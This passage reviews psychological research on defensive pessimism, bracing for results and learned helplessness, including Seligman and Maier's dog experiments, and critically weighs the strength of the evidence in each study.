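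After receiving false scores on the first test, optimists who thought they had done well rated their control over the result at 5.0 out of 7, while those who thought they had done badly rated it at 3.1. The defensive pessimists' ratings, 4.9 and 4.0, did not differ significantly. Norem and Cantor concluded that optimists protect their self-esteem after a failure by denying that they had control, while defensive pessimists have already protected theirs by expecting little. The defensive pessimists enjoyed success as much as the optimists did, which would not be expected of depressed people.

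The evidence for this difference in control is weaker than it appears. A significant gap in one group and a non-significant gap in the other don't prove that the groups differ, especially with only 17 or 18 people receiving each kind of feedback. The experiment also compared two kinds of people without changing anyone's strategy, so defensive pessimists might have performed just as well, or better, if they had been less pessimistic.

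### Telling defensive pessimists they will do well

In the second experiment in *Defensive pessimism*, their other 1986 paper, Norem and Cantor interfered with the strategy to see whether performance would suffer. *Defensive Pessimism and Goal Setting* (Guth, 2018) explains that they did this by encouraging some participants, telling them to expect to do well. Defensive pessimists who received this encouragement performed worse than those who didn't, but it didn't lower optimists' performance.

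Defensive pessimists who were encouraged and then did badly also denied having had control, as optimists do after a failure. According to Guth, encouragement draws attention to the gap between a person's good record and her low expectations. This makes the low expectations harder to maintain, so she starts the task anxious and unprepared for a bad result.

The finding that encouragement harms defensive pessimists' performance is the most striking result in the research on defensive pessimism, but later attempts to repeat it have had little success. In an undergraduate thesis, *The Effect of Encouragement on Defensive Pessimism as an Anxiety Amplifier*, Parra (2009) randomly assigned people to receive encouragement or none and gave them three sets of 15 anagrams. She wanted to know whether encouragement does harm by calming defensive pessimists so much that they lose their motivation, or by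 putting them under so much pressure that they can't concentrate. But encouragement did not disrupt their performance.

Guth's own experiment gave only weak support. She asked 256 people online to think of uses for everyday objects, such as a clothes hanger or a plastic cup. She told some to aim for 12 uses per object and others to do their best, and told about half of each group that she expected them to do very well. A specific goal generally helped, but Guth reports that it did not help defensive pessimists who had also received this encouragement.

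Before she adjusted for mood, self-efficacy and commitment to the goal, the p-value for this pattern was 0.10, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. She had measured all three after giving the encouragement, so adjusting for them could remove part of its effect or distort it. Participants also may not have taken in the encouragement, since those who received it did not report that others expected more of them (4.60 on a seven-point scale, against 4.75 for the rest).

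Other experimenters have tried to make defensive pessimists more hopeful in other ways. Norem describes a study by Sanna and others (2006) in which defensive pessimists performed worse after future successes were made to feel closer in time than future failures. In two further studies, putting them in a better mood also worsened their performance. These results make it more believable that optimism can hurt defensive pessimists, but they don't fix the weaknesses in the evidence about encouragement, which is what a friend or manager would offer.

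### Preventing people from worrying

In 1993, Norem and K. S. Shaun Illingworth interfered with participants' thinking rather than their expectations. Before an arithmetic task, they had some participants work through every outcome they could think of and distracted others so that they couldn't. Norem reports that distracted defensive pessimists scored lower, felt less in control and were more anxious. Further analysis suggested that the anxiety accounted for the lower scores. Optimists, by contrast, became more anxious and did worse when they had to reflect.

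The other part of that work was an experience-sampling study, which collects reports from people as they go about their lives. Over several weeks, Norem and Illingworth prompted some participants to think through what they were doing as they pursued their own goals. Defensive pessimists reported more progress when prompted. This tests the idea outside the laboratory, but people who have just thought carefully about their goals may also notice more progress or describe it more generously.

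The key prediction in both studies was an interaction, in which thinking things through would affect defensive pessimists and optimists differently. The claim that each group needs its own strategy depends on this interaction, which was not always significant. The results therefore support the theory, but not conclusively.

Spencer and Norem (1996) led participants through one of three guided exercises before a dart-throwing task. Participants imagined things going wrong, a flawless performance, or something relaxing and irrelevant, such as lying on a beach. Defensive pessimists scored highest after imagining things going wrong. They did less well after imagining success, so for them it seems to matter that the thoughts are negative, not just that they think about the task.

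Nobody in the experiment could use their negative thoughts to prepare. Maya benefits from imagining a broken projector because she then prints her slides, but someone who imagines missing a dartboard and throws a minute later has no time to practise. If negative thinking still helps, it must also change how people perform the task itself.

### What happens during the task

Worrying beforehand may leave a person less anxious during the task, because the real task seems mild compared with the disasters she imagined, and she can concentrate. Or worrying may keep her anxious, and the anxiety makes her more careful. Both explain why negative thinking might help, but they predict opposite effects on her anxiety during the task.

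In *The effects of negative reflection for defensive pessimists*, Seery, West and colleagues (2008) tested these ideas by measuring how people's hearts and blood vessels responded while they worked. The researchers call it challenge when people feel able to meet a demand and threat when they feel it exceeds their abilities. The heart beats faster and harder in both states, but under challenge the arteries widen and the heart pumps more blood, while under threat the arteries resist blood flow more and the heart's output stays level or falls. Seery and colleagues combined resistance and output into one index.

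They selected 27 defensive pessimists and 31 other students from a pool of 677, again requiring a record of academic success. The others had low scores for defensive pessimism but weren't necessarily optimists. After wearing the sensors for a resting period, each student wrote about four scenes that were negative, positive or relaxing, and then took a 12-question test. For each question, students saw three words, such as *base*, *snow* and *dance*, and had to find a word that linked them, in this case *ball*. The right answer usually seems obvious once a person has it, so the researchers treated wrong answers as guesses.

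Defensive pessimists showed a stronger threat response (d = 1.18) and got a higher percentage of their attempted answers right (d = 1.04) after negative scenes than after relaxing ones. After negative scenes, 17% of them guessed at least once, compared with 80% after relaxing ones. Among the other students, threat response and accuracy differed in the opposite direction, but not significantly. These results fit the idea that worry keeps defensive pessimists anxious and makes them careful.

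But the scenes had no significant effect on how many questions people got right. Defensive pessimists became choosier about when to answer, which could help on a test that penalizes wrong answers and hurt on one that rewards speed. The same caution might stop Maya from bluffing when she is asked a question, or make her too hesitant to answer.

The groups were also so small that the true effect on threat could be anywhere from about 0.1 to well over 2 standard deviations. The reported percentages and test statistics are consistent with one guesser among six defensive pessimists who wrote about negative scenes and eight among ten who wrote about relaxing ones.

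### Low expectations or thinking things through?

Defensive pessimism combines expecting a poor result with a kind of mental rehearsal, and either could explain its effects. The questionnaire can't separate the two because its pessimistic statements cover both. Experiments come closer to separating them because each interferes mainly with one part of the strategy.

| What the experimenters did | Effect on the low expectation | Effect on thinking about mishaps | How defensive pessimists did |
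|---|---|---|---|
| Told them to expect to do well | Raises it | Might reduce it | Worse in *Defensive pessimism*, no disruption in Parra |
| Distracted them before arithmetic | Leaves it mostly alone | Prevents it | Worse |
| Had them relax before throwing darts | Leaves it mostly alone | Prevents it | Worse |
| Had them imagine perfect dart throws | Might raise it | Replaces it with thoughts of success | Worse |
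| Had them write about relaxing scenes before a word test | Leaves it mostly alone | Prevents it | More guessing, no significant difference in correct answers |

The experiments with distraction and relaxation suggest that low expectations are not enough for defensive pessimists to perform well. The participants presumably remained pessimistic, but they did worse when they couldn't think about what might go wrong. The evidence that the low expectation itself helps comes mainly from the encouragement experiment, which other researchers have struggled to reproduce. Even if that result is sound, encouragement may do harm by persuading people that they can stop thinking about what might go wrong.

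Zimmerman and LaDuke describe work by Martin, Marsh and Debus that measured low expectations and thinking ahead separately. The results suggested that thinking ahead may be more useful, though the researchers wanted more work on how the two operate together. An experiment could test this by raising expectations for half the participants, distracting half of each group from thinking ahead, and comparing all four combinations, but none of the experiments above did so.

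Low expectations may still help by prompting people to think about what could go wrong. Spencer and Norem suggested that someone who predicts a bad result will look for specific reasons it might happen, and so learn what to fix. If Maya expected to do very well, she might never wonder whether the projector worked. If this is how low expectations help, a checklist or a critical colleague could prompt the same thinking without making her pessimistic.

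Another explanation involves mood. Norem cites research by Sanna (1998) in which defensive pessimists in a good mood spent less time imagining what might happen and then performed worse. They may take feeling bad as a sign that they haven't done enough, and stop when they feel good. If so, the forecast, the anxiety and the planning would be hard to separate, because each keeps the others going.

Laboratory tasks may also miss much of the benefit because they leave no time to prepare. Norem reports that researchers found that during an outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS, defensive pessimists worried more than strategic optimists and also took more of the precautions that health authorities recommended. Unlike participants in the dart and word tasks, these people could take practical steps, but the study compared different people, so it can't show that worry caused the precautions.

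### Matching the strategy to the person

Most of these experiments compare defensive pessimists with strategic optimists, like Maya's relaxed colleague. Strategic optimists feel little anxiety and set high expectations. They prepare, but avoid thinking about how well or badly things might turn out. If the result disappoints them, they tend to console themselves by imagining how it could have been worse.

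Norem reports that strategic optimists and defensive pessimists each do best with their own approach and worse with the other's. In the experiments on reflection and imagery, optimists became more anxious and performed worse when they had to think about the task and imagine correcting mistakes. A good mood also seems to suit optimists but harms defensive pessimists. Norem's explanation is that strategic optimists have no anxiety to manage, so imagining mishaps makes them anxious, while defensive pessimists are already anxious, and trying to relax leaves them still anxious and without a plan.

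Norem thinks it is fairer to compare defensive pessimists with people who are just as anxious but don't use the strategy than with optimists. A comparison with optimists makes the strategy look like a disadvantage if defensive pessimists do as well but feel worse. She and Andreas Burdzovic followed students from their first year of college until the year after they graduated. The defensive pessimists and the other anxious students began with similarly low self-esteem. Over the years, it rose among the defensive pessimists, almost to the level of the strategic optimists, and fell among the other anxious students.

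Nobody had assigned these students to a strategy, though. Defensive pessimists have a record of success by definition, and if the other anxious students had done less well before college, that difference might explain why the defensive pessimists' self-esteem rose. Students who can turn worry into plans may also have other strengths that help them.

Not all comparisons with other anxious people favour defensive pessimists, either. *The role of the cognitive coping strategy of defensive pessimism*, a dissertation by Schoneman on public speaking, found that among people who worried more about how others would judge them, those who used defensive pessimism more showed more avoidance and remembered more of their unsuccessful speeches. It found none of the predicted benefits for coping with anxiety. This is a problem for the theory, because the strategy is supposed to help people like fearful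 speakers. Norem nevertheless cites the dissertation as evidence that socially anxious people who use the strategy are less likely to avoid social situations.

Defensive pessimism also seems suited to law, since lawyers are paid to anticipate trouble. One study found that optimistic law students got worse grades than their classmates, and the researchers suggested that defensive pessimism might be the reason. Zimmerman and LaDuke later looked for a connection between the strategy and law-school grades and found none. Students who used defensive pessimism got similar grades to those who used strategic optimism, as one would expect if each group had found an approach that suited it. But this doesn't show that either group would have done worse after switching strategies.

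Norem advises anxious people not to switch away from defensive pessimism. In an interview for *The Upside of Pessimism* (Khazan, 2014), she said that there is nothing wrong with being positive, but that it is unrealistic to ask people who aren't positive to pretend they are. She added that their anxiety feels real to them and that ignoring it doesn't work out well. Some defensive pessimists were glad to learn that their habit had a name, because they could use it to get a parent or spouse to leave them alone.

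If Norem is right, a supervisor who wants better talks shouldn't give everyone the same advice. Asking the whole team to list everything that could go wrong might help Maya but unsettle her relaxed colleague, and telling them both to stop worrying might do the reverse. The supervisor could ask each of them how they usually prepare and let them keep doing what has worked.

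## What does defensive pessimism cost, and when does it fail?

Maya spends two uneasy weeks preparing for each talk. An early long-term study suggested that preparing for everything this way might wear someone out over the years. Nancy Cantor and Norem (1989) followed students into their third year of college. Those who had been defensive pessimists as first-year students did well that year, but by the third they reported more psychological symptoms, significantly more stress and less satisfaction with life than optimists did, and their average grades were slightly lower. Cantor and Norem took this as a sign that the strategy's harmful effects could build up.

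### A disputed follow-up

Norem later had doubts about this conclusion because she and Cantor had not controlled for the students' stress or grades at the start, so they never directly tested whether either had changed. Suppose a defensive pessimist rates her stress at 7 out of 10 when she arrives at college, an optimist rates his at 4, and neither rating has changed two years later. A researcher who looks only at the third year will see a three-point gap and might blame the strategy for it, although neither student has become more stressed. The stress may even have come first and given her a reason to adopt the strategy.

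Norem also objects that defensive pessimists should be compared with equally anxious people. She likens optimists to runners on a clear course and defensive pessimists to runners covering the same distance over hurdles. In her later study with Burdzovic, the defensive pessimists ended up ahead of the other anxious students on virtually every outcome, including self-esteem. According to a profile of Norem in the University of Chicago Magazine, anxious people without a strategy tend to fare badly. Some avoid whatever frightens them, and others procrastinate or turn to drink or drugs.

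These data weaken the case against defensive pessimism but don't settle it. The later study used somewhat different measures, and the result Norem emphasizes is about self-esteem, whereas the original worry was about stress and grades. A student's self-esteem can rise every year even as she becomes more tired. The strategy could also be a strain even if it is better than panic. To find out, researchers would have to teach it to some anxious students and not to others, then follow both groups for years.

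Other writers treat the long-term harm as established. *Associations between Profiles of Self-Esteem and Achievement Goals*, a 2019 paper on university students, describes the strategy as usually good for grades in the short term but significantly harmful to emotional health in the long run. Berry (2007), in *An exploration of defensive pessimism, explanatory style, and expectations*, found that defensive pessimism was associated with several kinds of psychological symptom. But anxious people would report more symptoms whether or not the strategy caused them.

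The evidence on depression can also mislead. Showers and Ruben compared defensive pessimists with depressed people. Critics cite their research because defensive pessimists were more depressed than optimists, while Norem cites it as evidence that defensive pessimists are at little risk of depression. Both could be right, since a person can be gloomier than an optimist without being close to ill.

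Norem describes a study by Brower and Ketterhagen (2004) that linked defensive pessimism to persistence among African American students at predominantly white colleges. Those who used the strategy stayed enrolled at about the same rate as white students, while those who didn't were significantly more likely to leave. The researchers argued that these students couldn't risk even a short-term failure, because others might take it as confirming a stereotype. But defensive pessimists have good records, and students with good records may be more likely to stay anyway.

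### Low expectations and thinking ahead, measured separately

Andrew Martin, Herbert Marsh and Raymond Debus split defensive pessimism into defensive expectations (setting low expectations) and reflectivity (thinking through what might happen). In *Self-handicapping and defensive pessimism* (2001), they report that students who set low expectations persisted less and managed their own studying worse, while students who thought ahead more persisted more and managed their studying better.

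Martin, Marsh and Debus (2003) followed 328 students through their first two years at university. Low expectations predicted worse academic outcomes, while thinking ahead predicted more engagement with academic work. Students who were unsure how much control they had over their results tended to expect less and think ahead more. Those who cared about mastering the material also thought ahead more but were less likely to set low expectations.

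The difference may come from the two motives in Atkinson's model, the wish to succeed and the wish to avoid failure. In *A quadripolar need achievement representation of self-handicapping and defensive pessimism* (2001), Martin, Marsh and Debus found that low expectations mainly reflected a wish to avoid failure, while students who thought ahead wanted to succeed as much as they wanted to avoid failure. This analysis also used 328 students in their first two years, apparently the same ones, so it doesn't independently confirm the other results.

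Defensive pessimists could do well on average even if their pessimism hurts them. Suppose that expecting little lowers a student's exam score by three marks and thinking ahead raises it by five. A defensive pessimist does both, so she scores two marks higher than a student who does neither, but three marks lower than a hopeful student who thinks ahead.

*If you plan, then you can* (2009) describes two studies that support something like this account. Thinking ahead made defensive pessimists' goals more important to them, increased their effort, and made them expect failure to hurt less. It also raised their initial expectations, which suggests that thinking ahead partly undoes the pessimism that is supposed to motivate it. Pessimism hurt their performance by making them more anxious and lowering their expectations.

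Norem would object to treating the parts separately, because she argues that the processes in a strategy have a combined effect that researchers miss when they study each one alone. If Maya thinks about broken projectors only because she expects a bad talk, then making her more hopeful would regain her the three marks but lose her the five. Martin and colleagues compared students who differed in how well they expected to do and how much they thought ahead, so their results can't show what would happen if one student's expectations rose.

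Low expectations may also be accurate. A student who knows she has missed half the lectures can predict a bad year without causing it. Following students over time shows that the low expectation came before the bad result, but it doesn't rule out an earlier cause of both.

### Making excuses in advance

Procrastination can also be a form of self-handicapping, as Norem points out, and it can be less obvious than staying out late before a talk. A student who starts an essay the night before it is due can blame a low mark on lack of time, which is less painful than blaming it on lack of ability.

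Self-handicappers and defensive pessimists often share a fear of failure. *Testing a model of antecedents and consequences of defensive pessimism and self-handicapping* (2010) used questionnaires from 534 British school pupils in physical education, where classmates can watch each other fail. Pupils who were more afraid of failing were more likely to use either strategy.

But the two groups respond to the fear differently. Norem describes a 1995 study by Garcia in which seventh graders who used defensive pessimism coped better with distractions and competing demands than those who self-handicapped. They also felt more able to remain good students. So a pupil can set low expectations for a test and still have fairly high self-efficacy.

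In the 2001 study by Martin and colleagues, students who self-handicapped a lot got lower end-of-year grades and were less likely to be attending a year later. In the 2003 study, self-handicapping did more academic harm than low expectations did. Schwinger (2021) writes that habitual self-handicapping does far-reaching harm to students' education and wellbeing.

The strategies may be harder to tell apart in practice. In a 2025 preprint, *Defensive pessimism influences approaches to learning psychological well-being and academic performance*, 628 undergraduates at the University of Ioannina in Greece filled in questionnaires about their habits and reported their own grades. Defensive pessimism was not directly related to grades, wellbeing or approaches to learning. But students who scored higher on it procrastinated more, and those who procrastinated more had lower grades and wellbeing. The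 preprint recommends helping students cope better rather than trying to remove their pessimistic thoughts.

If this is right, the strategy fails when imagining a bad result makes someone put off the work that could prevent it. But the researchers measured defensive pessimism by combining items from a questionnaire on psychological defences, so they may have identified different people than Norem's studies did. Causation could also run the other way, since a student who hasn't started her essay has good reason to be pessimistic about it.

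### Bracing for the result

Many people become more pessimistic just before they get a result, which psychologists call bracing. *Anxiety and Outcome Predictions* (Shepperd, Grace and colleagues, 2005) describes an earlier study in which students predicted their score on the same exam four times. Three weeks before the exam, they were optimistic. Their predictions were accurate immediately after the exam and again half an hour before they got their scores. In the last few moments, they predicted lower scores than they had earned.

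Some of this shift could come from new information, because a student who has seen the questions knows more about how she did. But Shepperd and colleagues asked psychology students why they had lowered their predictions while a professor was handing back exams, and only 11% of the 96 who gave a usable reason mentioned learning something new. The most common reasons were avoiding disappointment (37%) and feeling anxious or insecure about the score (26%).

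Their experiment tested whether anxiety causes the shift. They gave 108 students a cup of coffee and a 40-question verbal test. Some students then expected to get their scores in three days, while others learned they would get them before leaving. The coffee was always decaffeinated, but the experimenter told some students in each group that it was highly caffeinated and might make them tremble or feel anxious.

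Students who knew the coffee was decaffeinated were optimistic when they had three days to wait for their scores, but not when they were about to see them. Students who could blame their nerves on the coffee were optimistic in both cases, even though they reported more anxiety. Anxiety therefore seems to make people pessimistic when they think it is about the result. The effect needs a larger test, since each of the four groups had only about 25 people. Even those who thought they had drunk strong coffee rated its influence on their feelings at 3.9 out of 9.

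Shepperd and colleagues count defensive pessimism, in which a person predicts disaster and uses her anxiety to prevent it, as one form of bracing. She can use her anxiety that way only while there is still time to prepare. Once she has handed in the exam, a low prediction can soften the disappointment or, if she is superstitious, make her feel she has avoided a jinx, but it can't improve her score. A defensive pessimist sets low expectations before she starts revising, whereas bracing can also affect someone who was cheerful throughout.

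A low prediction may therefore be weak evidence of how someone worked. If she made it while waiting for bad news, it may reflect her nerves at that moment more than any view that guided her effort.

### Expecting bad outcomes in general

Dispositional pessimism is broader than any of these habits. The widely used Life Orientation Test asks people whether they expect things in their lives to turn out well or badly. Guth cites research in which scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of up to 0.79 between tests taken 28 months apart. Defensive pessimism depends more on the situation. Norem estimates in the University of Chicago Magazine that 25% to 30% of Americans use it consistently in any one area of life, such as work.

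Research has often linked optimism to better physical and mental health, but a finding about people's general outlook doesn't mean that someone who prepares for a talk by planning for a broken projector should stop. A person may be hopeful about her life and still picture every possible mishap before she speaks in public, while a dispositional pessimist may expect the talk to go badly and make no plans to prevent it.

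Researchers have much more data on general outlook than on defensive pessimism. *Optimism versus pessimism* (Scheier et al., 2020) pooled 61 samples with 221,133 people to study physical health. No comparable meta-analysis of defensive pessimism seems to exist, so there is no good estimate of its average effect or of how much publication bias has inflated it.

### How good is the evidence?

Most of the experiments used a few dozen students and tasks that took minutes. Outside the laboratory, the college studies lasted for years, but the students still mostly faced exams and deadlines on known dates. With a known date, students know when to prepare and when they can stop worrying, and defensive pessimists seem to relax once the event is over. They might never get that relief on a project that runs for decades with no clear end.

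The strategy is also hard to separate from anxiety. Norem reports that people who use defensive pessimism are reliably higher in trait anxiety (a general tendency to be anxious) and neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotion). They also have lower self-esteem than strategic optimists. If defensive pessimists do worse when an experimenter distracts them, the reason might be that distraction harms the performance of any anxious person with a test coming up. A better experiment would also distract equally anxious people who don't use the strategy. If only the defensive pessimists did worse, that would be much stronger evidence for Norem's account.

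Researchers also disagree on how to measure the strategy. Parra found that four negative items from the Defensive Pessimism Questionnaire were more reliable and valid than the full scale. *Psychometric characteristics and factorial structures of the Defensive Pessimism Questionnaire—Spanish Version* describes pessimism and reflection as two domains that may act independently. If they do, someone who expects the worst could get the same total score as someone who plans carefully, and the total would not show the difference that Martin and colleagues found.

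Apart from the theses on encouragement, few independent studies have tried to repeat the original experiments, and newer studies have their own problems. *Understanding the role of stress, personality and coping on learning motivation*, a 2022 study of university students during the pandemic, found no difference in motivation to learn between anxious defensive pessimists and optimists. But to exclude people whose pessimism was realistic, the researchers selected defensive pessimists who were also in the top quarter for satisfaction with their course, and satisfied students may be more motivated whatever strategy they use. Finding no difference between small, selected groups also doesn't show that they are equally motivated.

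Some of the research was done outside universities, including the SARS research and the study of school pupils. Norem also mentions similar but unpublished results from the early HIV/AIDS epidemic, when gay men who worried more took more precautions. She thinks the strategy may be especially useful when a bad outcome is likely or serious. Groups may benefit too, since a pessimist can notice dangers that colleagues overlook. Norem's example is NASA, which ignored or punished people who raised problems before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. But pessimism can also irritate other people, and a warning is of little use if nobody listens to the person giving it.

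*How Do Failed Entrepreneurs Cope with Their Prior Failure* (2021) applies the idea to people who have lost one business and want to start another. They are a hard case for the theory because they have already failed and may be right to expect to fail again. Experiments on successful students can't show whether imagining mishaps helps someone whose pessimism is accurate, particularly if she can do little about them.

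## When does lack of control make people stop trying?

An entrepreneur whose business failed may be right that she could not have saved it. Research on learned helplessness examines how such experiences affect later effort. It began by accident in the 1960s, in Richard Solomon's animal laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. Maier, Peterson and Schwartz, in *From Helplessness to Hope*, recount that two graduate students gave dogs a series of signalled shocks and then tried to teach them to avoid shock in a different apparatus. Many of the dogs did not even learn to escape it, which spoiled the experiment. Two other students, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, thought this failure might be more interesting than the theory the laboratory was testing.

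The dogs could not control the early shocks, which started and stopped on a fixed schedule. Seligman and Maier suspected that this lack of control, rather than the pain, had made the dogs passive.

### Shocks that some dogs could stop

Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, tested this with 24 dogs in three groups of eight. They strapped each dog in the first group into a hammock and gave it 64 shocks to the hind feet, about 90 seconds apart. A dog could end a shock by pressing a panel beside its head, and all eight learned to do so. The second group received the same number of shocks, but pressing the panel did nothing. Each shock lasted as long as the first group's average for the corresponding shock. The third group received no shocks at this stage.

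A day later, each dog had ten trials in a box with two compartments. In each trial, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later the floor delivered a shock that stopped when the dog jumped over a shoulder-high barrier. A dog that jumped during the ten seconds avoided the shock. If the dog hadn't jumped within a minute of the lights dimming, the trial ended and counted as a failure.

| Earlier experience | Dogs that failed 9 or 10 trials | Average failures out of 10 | Average time to jump |
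|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks they could stop | 0 of 8 | 2.63 | 27.0 seconds |
| Matched shocks they could not stop | 6 of 8 | 7.25 | 48.2 seconds |
| No shocks | 1 of 8 | 2.25 | 25.9 seconds |

Only the dogs without control over the shocks did badly. The dogs with control received the same amount of shock but did about as well as dogs that had never been shocked, so pain alone did not explain the passivity. Without the group that had control, Seligman and Maier could not have told whether the harm came from the shocks or from the lack of control over them.

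The matching was not perfect because the second group received average durations, so no dog had exactly the same shocks as a particular dog in the first group. Later researchers fixed this by pairing each animal with a partner. Seligman and Maier also dropped two dogs from the first group because they never learned to use the panel, which might have left that group with better learners. They tested one of the two in the box, and it escaped normally, but the other was too ill to test.

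The dogs that couldn't control the shocks typically stopped pressing the panel after about 30 of them. In the box, some occasionally jumped the barrier and ended the shock, but then went back to enduring it on the next trial. An ordinary dog that jumps successfully once is likely to jump again. These dogs seemed to try less and to learn less from trying when it worked.

In a second experiment, nine dogs learned to escape shocks in the box before they had shocks in the hammock that they couldn't stop. In the hammock, they pressed the useless panels more than dogs without this earlier success. When they returned to the box, they escaped about as well as dogs that had never had the hammock shocks. Another nine dogs started with shocks in the box that they couldn't control, and this didn't protect them. The researchers later called the protective effect immunization.

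Dogs that had already become passive could recover. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) repeatedly forced such dogs to make the movement that ended the shock, which made them more likely to escape.

### Control is a difference between two probabilities

Seligman and Maier proposed that a dog in the second group learned that a shock was no more likely to end if it did something than if it did nothing. The dog then had no reason to act, and it carried this lesson into the box. Their idea gives a precise definition of control:

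controllability = P(outcome if one acts) − P(outcome if one does not act).

The dog has to keep track of how likely an outcome is both when it acts and when it does nothing. Baratta, Seligman and Maier explain in *From helplessness to controllability* that this set the theory apart from the behaviourism of the time, which assumed that animals learned only from what closely followed their actions. An animal that ignored what happened when it did nothing could not tell whether its action had caused an outcome or merely coincided with it.

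| Chance of success if she acts | Chance if she does not | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | None |
| 50% | 50% | None |
| 2% | 1% | 1 percentage point |
| 75% | 25% | 50 percentage points |

Someone who can raise her chance of success from 1% to 2% has some control, although she will almost certainly fail. In helplessness theory, control depends only on how much her effort changes that chance, so the theory does not predict that low odds alone will make people give up. It also implies that someone who is sure things will turn out well whatever she does should be as passive as someone who is sure they will turn out badly.

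But small amounts of control are hard to notice. The person with the 2% chance would need to act about 2,300 times and hold back another 2,300 times to have an 80% chance of detecting whether acting helps, using a standard two-sided test at the 5% level. At one trial a day, that would take more than twelve years. If the probabilities were 75% and 25%, about a dozen trials of each kind would be enough.

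If the person with the 2% chance acted 100 times and did nothing 100 times, there would be about a 40% chance that acting brought her no more successes than doing nothing. She might then reasonably but wrongly conclude that her efforts are useless. People trying to prevent a single catastrophe, such as one caused by AI, can't run repeated trials of the final outcome, so they have to judge their control from arguments and from smaller results along the way.

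### Noise and unsolvable puzzles

In *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, Hiroto (1974) adapted the dog experiment for 96 psychology students, replacing shocks with a loud tone. He told two groups that they could do something to stop the tone, but pressing a button worked for only one of them. A third group skipped this stage. All the students then tried to stop the tone by sliding a knob to one side of a box, and to the opposite side on the next trial.

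Students who had been unable to stop the tone in the first stage failed to stop it on more than half of the 18 later trials. Those who had been able to stop it failed on 13%, and those who had skipped the first stage failed on 11%. But the students without control had also heard more noise, an average of 5 seconds per trial compared with 1.4 seconds for those with control. The two groups rated the tone about equally unpleasant, which is some evidence that the extra noise doesn't explain the result, but Hiroto's experiment separated control from exposure less well than the dog experiment had.

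Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, matched the noise properly and tested whether helplessness would spread from one kind of task to another. They ran four experiments at once, each with three groups of eight students. In two experiments, the first stage was a tone that one group could stop, one could not stop, and one simply listened to. In the other two, it was a set of puzzles in which students worked out which feature of a pattern, such as its colour or border, the experimenter had chosen as correct. In the unsolvable version, the experimenter called answers right or wrong on a fixed schedule, so no feature was consistently correct.

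The students then did either the knob task or 20 anagrams. Every anagram had its letters scrambled in the same order, so *triad* became IARDT, and students who spotted the pattern could solve the rest quickly. Students who hadn't been able to stop the tone did worse at both tasks. Those who had worked on unsolvable puzzles did worse with the knob, but not significantly worse at anagrams. When the experimenters repeated that last experiment with four unsolvable puzzles instead of three, students did worse at anagrams too.

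This spread between tasks counts against the idea that the students had merely picked up a bad physical habit, since that wouldn't stop someone unscrambling a word. Still, each group had only eight people, the main tests looked for a difference in just one direction, and Hiroto and Seligman reran the one experiment that hadn't worked. They also replaced six students who couldn't solve the solvable puzzles, which may have left that group with better puzzle-solvers. The groups that only looked at the puzzles weren't selected this way, so comparisons with them are safer.

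The human experiments also combined lack of control with failure. For a dog in the hammock, the shock ended at the same moment whether or not its panel worked. But students without control saw a red light after every tone, showing that they hadn't stopped it, or heard that their answer to a puzzle was wrong. Their counterparts with control saw a green light or got the answer right. Students in the groups without control agreed more than the others both that they couldn't solve the problem and that nobody could. Their poor performance might therefore have come from doubts about their own ability, a belief that the task was impossible, or both.

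It isn't clear that these students stopped trying, either. All the groups reported trying about equally hard, although such reports are unreliable. Maier and Seligman's (1976) research review, *Learned Helplessness*, described motivational, cognitive and emotional effects of uncontrollable events. A student who misses the pattern in the anagrams may have lost interest, or she may be working hard but failing to notice what works. Maier and colleagues mention that people in these early studies often stuck with strategies that weren't working, which is closer to persistence than to quitting.

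### How people explain a failure

*Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* describes an experiment in which students who weren't depressed did worse at anagrams after trying unsolvable problems. Depressed students did similarly poorly without trying those problems first. But when depressed students blamed their failure on the difficulty of the problems instead of their own incompetence, they did much better. Failure seemed to harm later performance only if it made people think less of their own competence.

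The original theory couldn't easily explain this, because a person who blames the problems has still learned that her answers make no difference. Nor could it explain why some people stay helpless for months and others for an afternoon, or why only some of them lose self-esteem. *Learned Helplessness in Humans* (Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale, 1978) revised the theory to account for all three. In the revised theory, a person who meets a bad event she can't control asks why it happened, and her explanation determines how she responds.

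Consider a scientist whose grant application has failed for the third time.

| What she asks herself | One answer | The opposite answer | What the answer affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cause in me? | Internal: "I write poor applications" | External: "The funder has very little money" | Whether she loses self-esteem |
| Will it last? | Stable: "I will never learn to do this" | Unstable: "I was ill each time" | How long she stays helpless |
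| How much else will it affect? | Global: "I'm no good at research" | Specific: "This one funder dislikes my topic" | How far the helplessness spreads |

The answers can occur in any combination. "The whole system is permanently corrupt" is external, but it is also stable and global, so it could leave her helpless for years without making her think less of herself. An internal explanation can be encouraging if it is unstable. If she thinks she rushed the application, she can take more time over the next one.

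Abramson and colleagues also distinguished personal from universal helplessness. If a drought ruins every farm in a region, the farmers' helplessness is universal because none of them can control the outcome. If one farmer's crop fails while her neighbours' crops thrive, and she can't work out what they are doing differently, her helplessness is personal. Farmers in either situation may stop planting, but the one whose neighbours succeeded is more likely to blame herself, and only she would benefit from farming lessons. Personal helplessness resembles low self-efficacy, which Bandura had criticized the original theory for ignoring.

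People also differ in how they habitually explain events, which psychologists call explanatory style. Someone with a pessimistic style tends to give internal, stable and global explanations for bad events. This isn't the same as expecting bad events to happen. The scientist might think her next application has only a 10% chance and still blame each rejection on bad luck. In the revised theory, a pessimistic style does harm only when bad events actually happen, so it should make little difference to someone whose applications keep succeeding.

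Maier and colleagues note that the standard questionnaire on explanatory style doesn't measure how much control people think they have, because the theory came out of laboratory experiments in which the experimenter decides what participants can control. Yet some evidence suggests that "pessimistic" explanations may be useful for events that people see as controllable. If the scientist blames her own poor writing and thinks she can improve it, she has found something to change. Maier and colleagues also warn against urging people to think positively when their circumstances really are bad, because reality strongly influences how people explain events.

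### Insurance agents who stayed

Selling life insurance involves constant rejection, and many new agents quit within a year. In a 1986 paper, Martin Seligman and Peter Schulman used the job to test the revised theory outside the laboratory. They gave 103 newly hired agents a questionnaire on explanatory style and followed them for a year. The more optimistic half stayed in the job at twice the rate of the more pessimistic half and sold more. In a separate group of 94 experienced agents, the more optimistic half had sold 37% more in their first two years.

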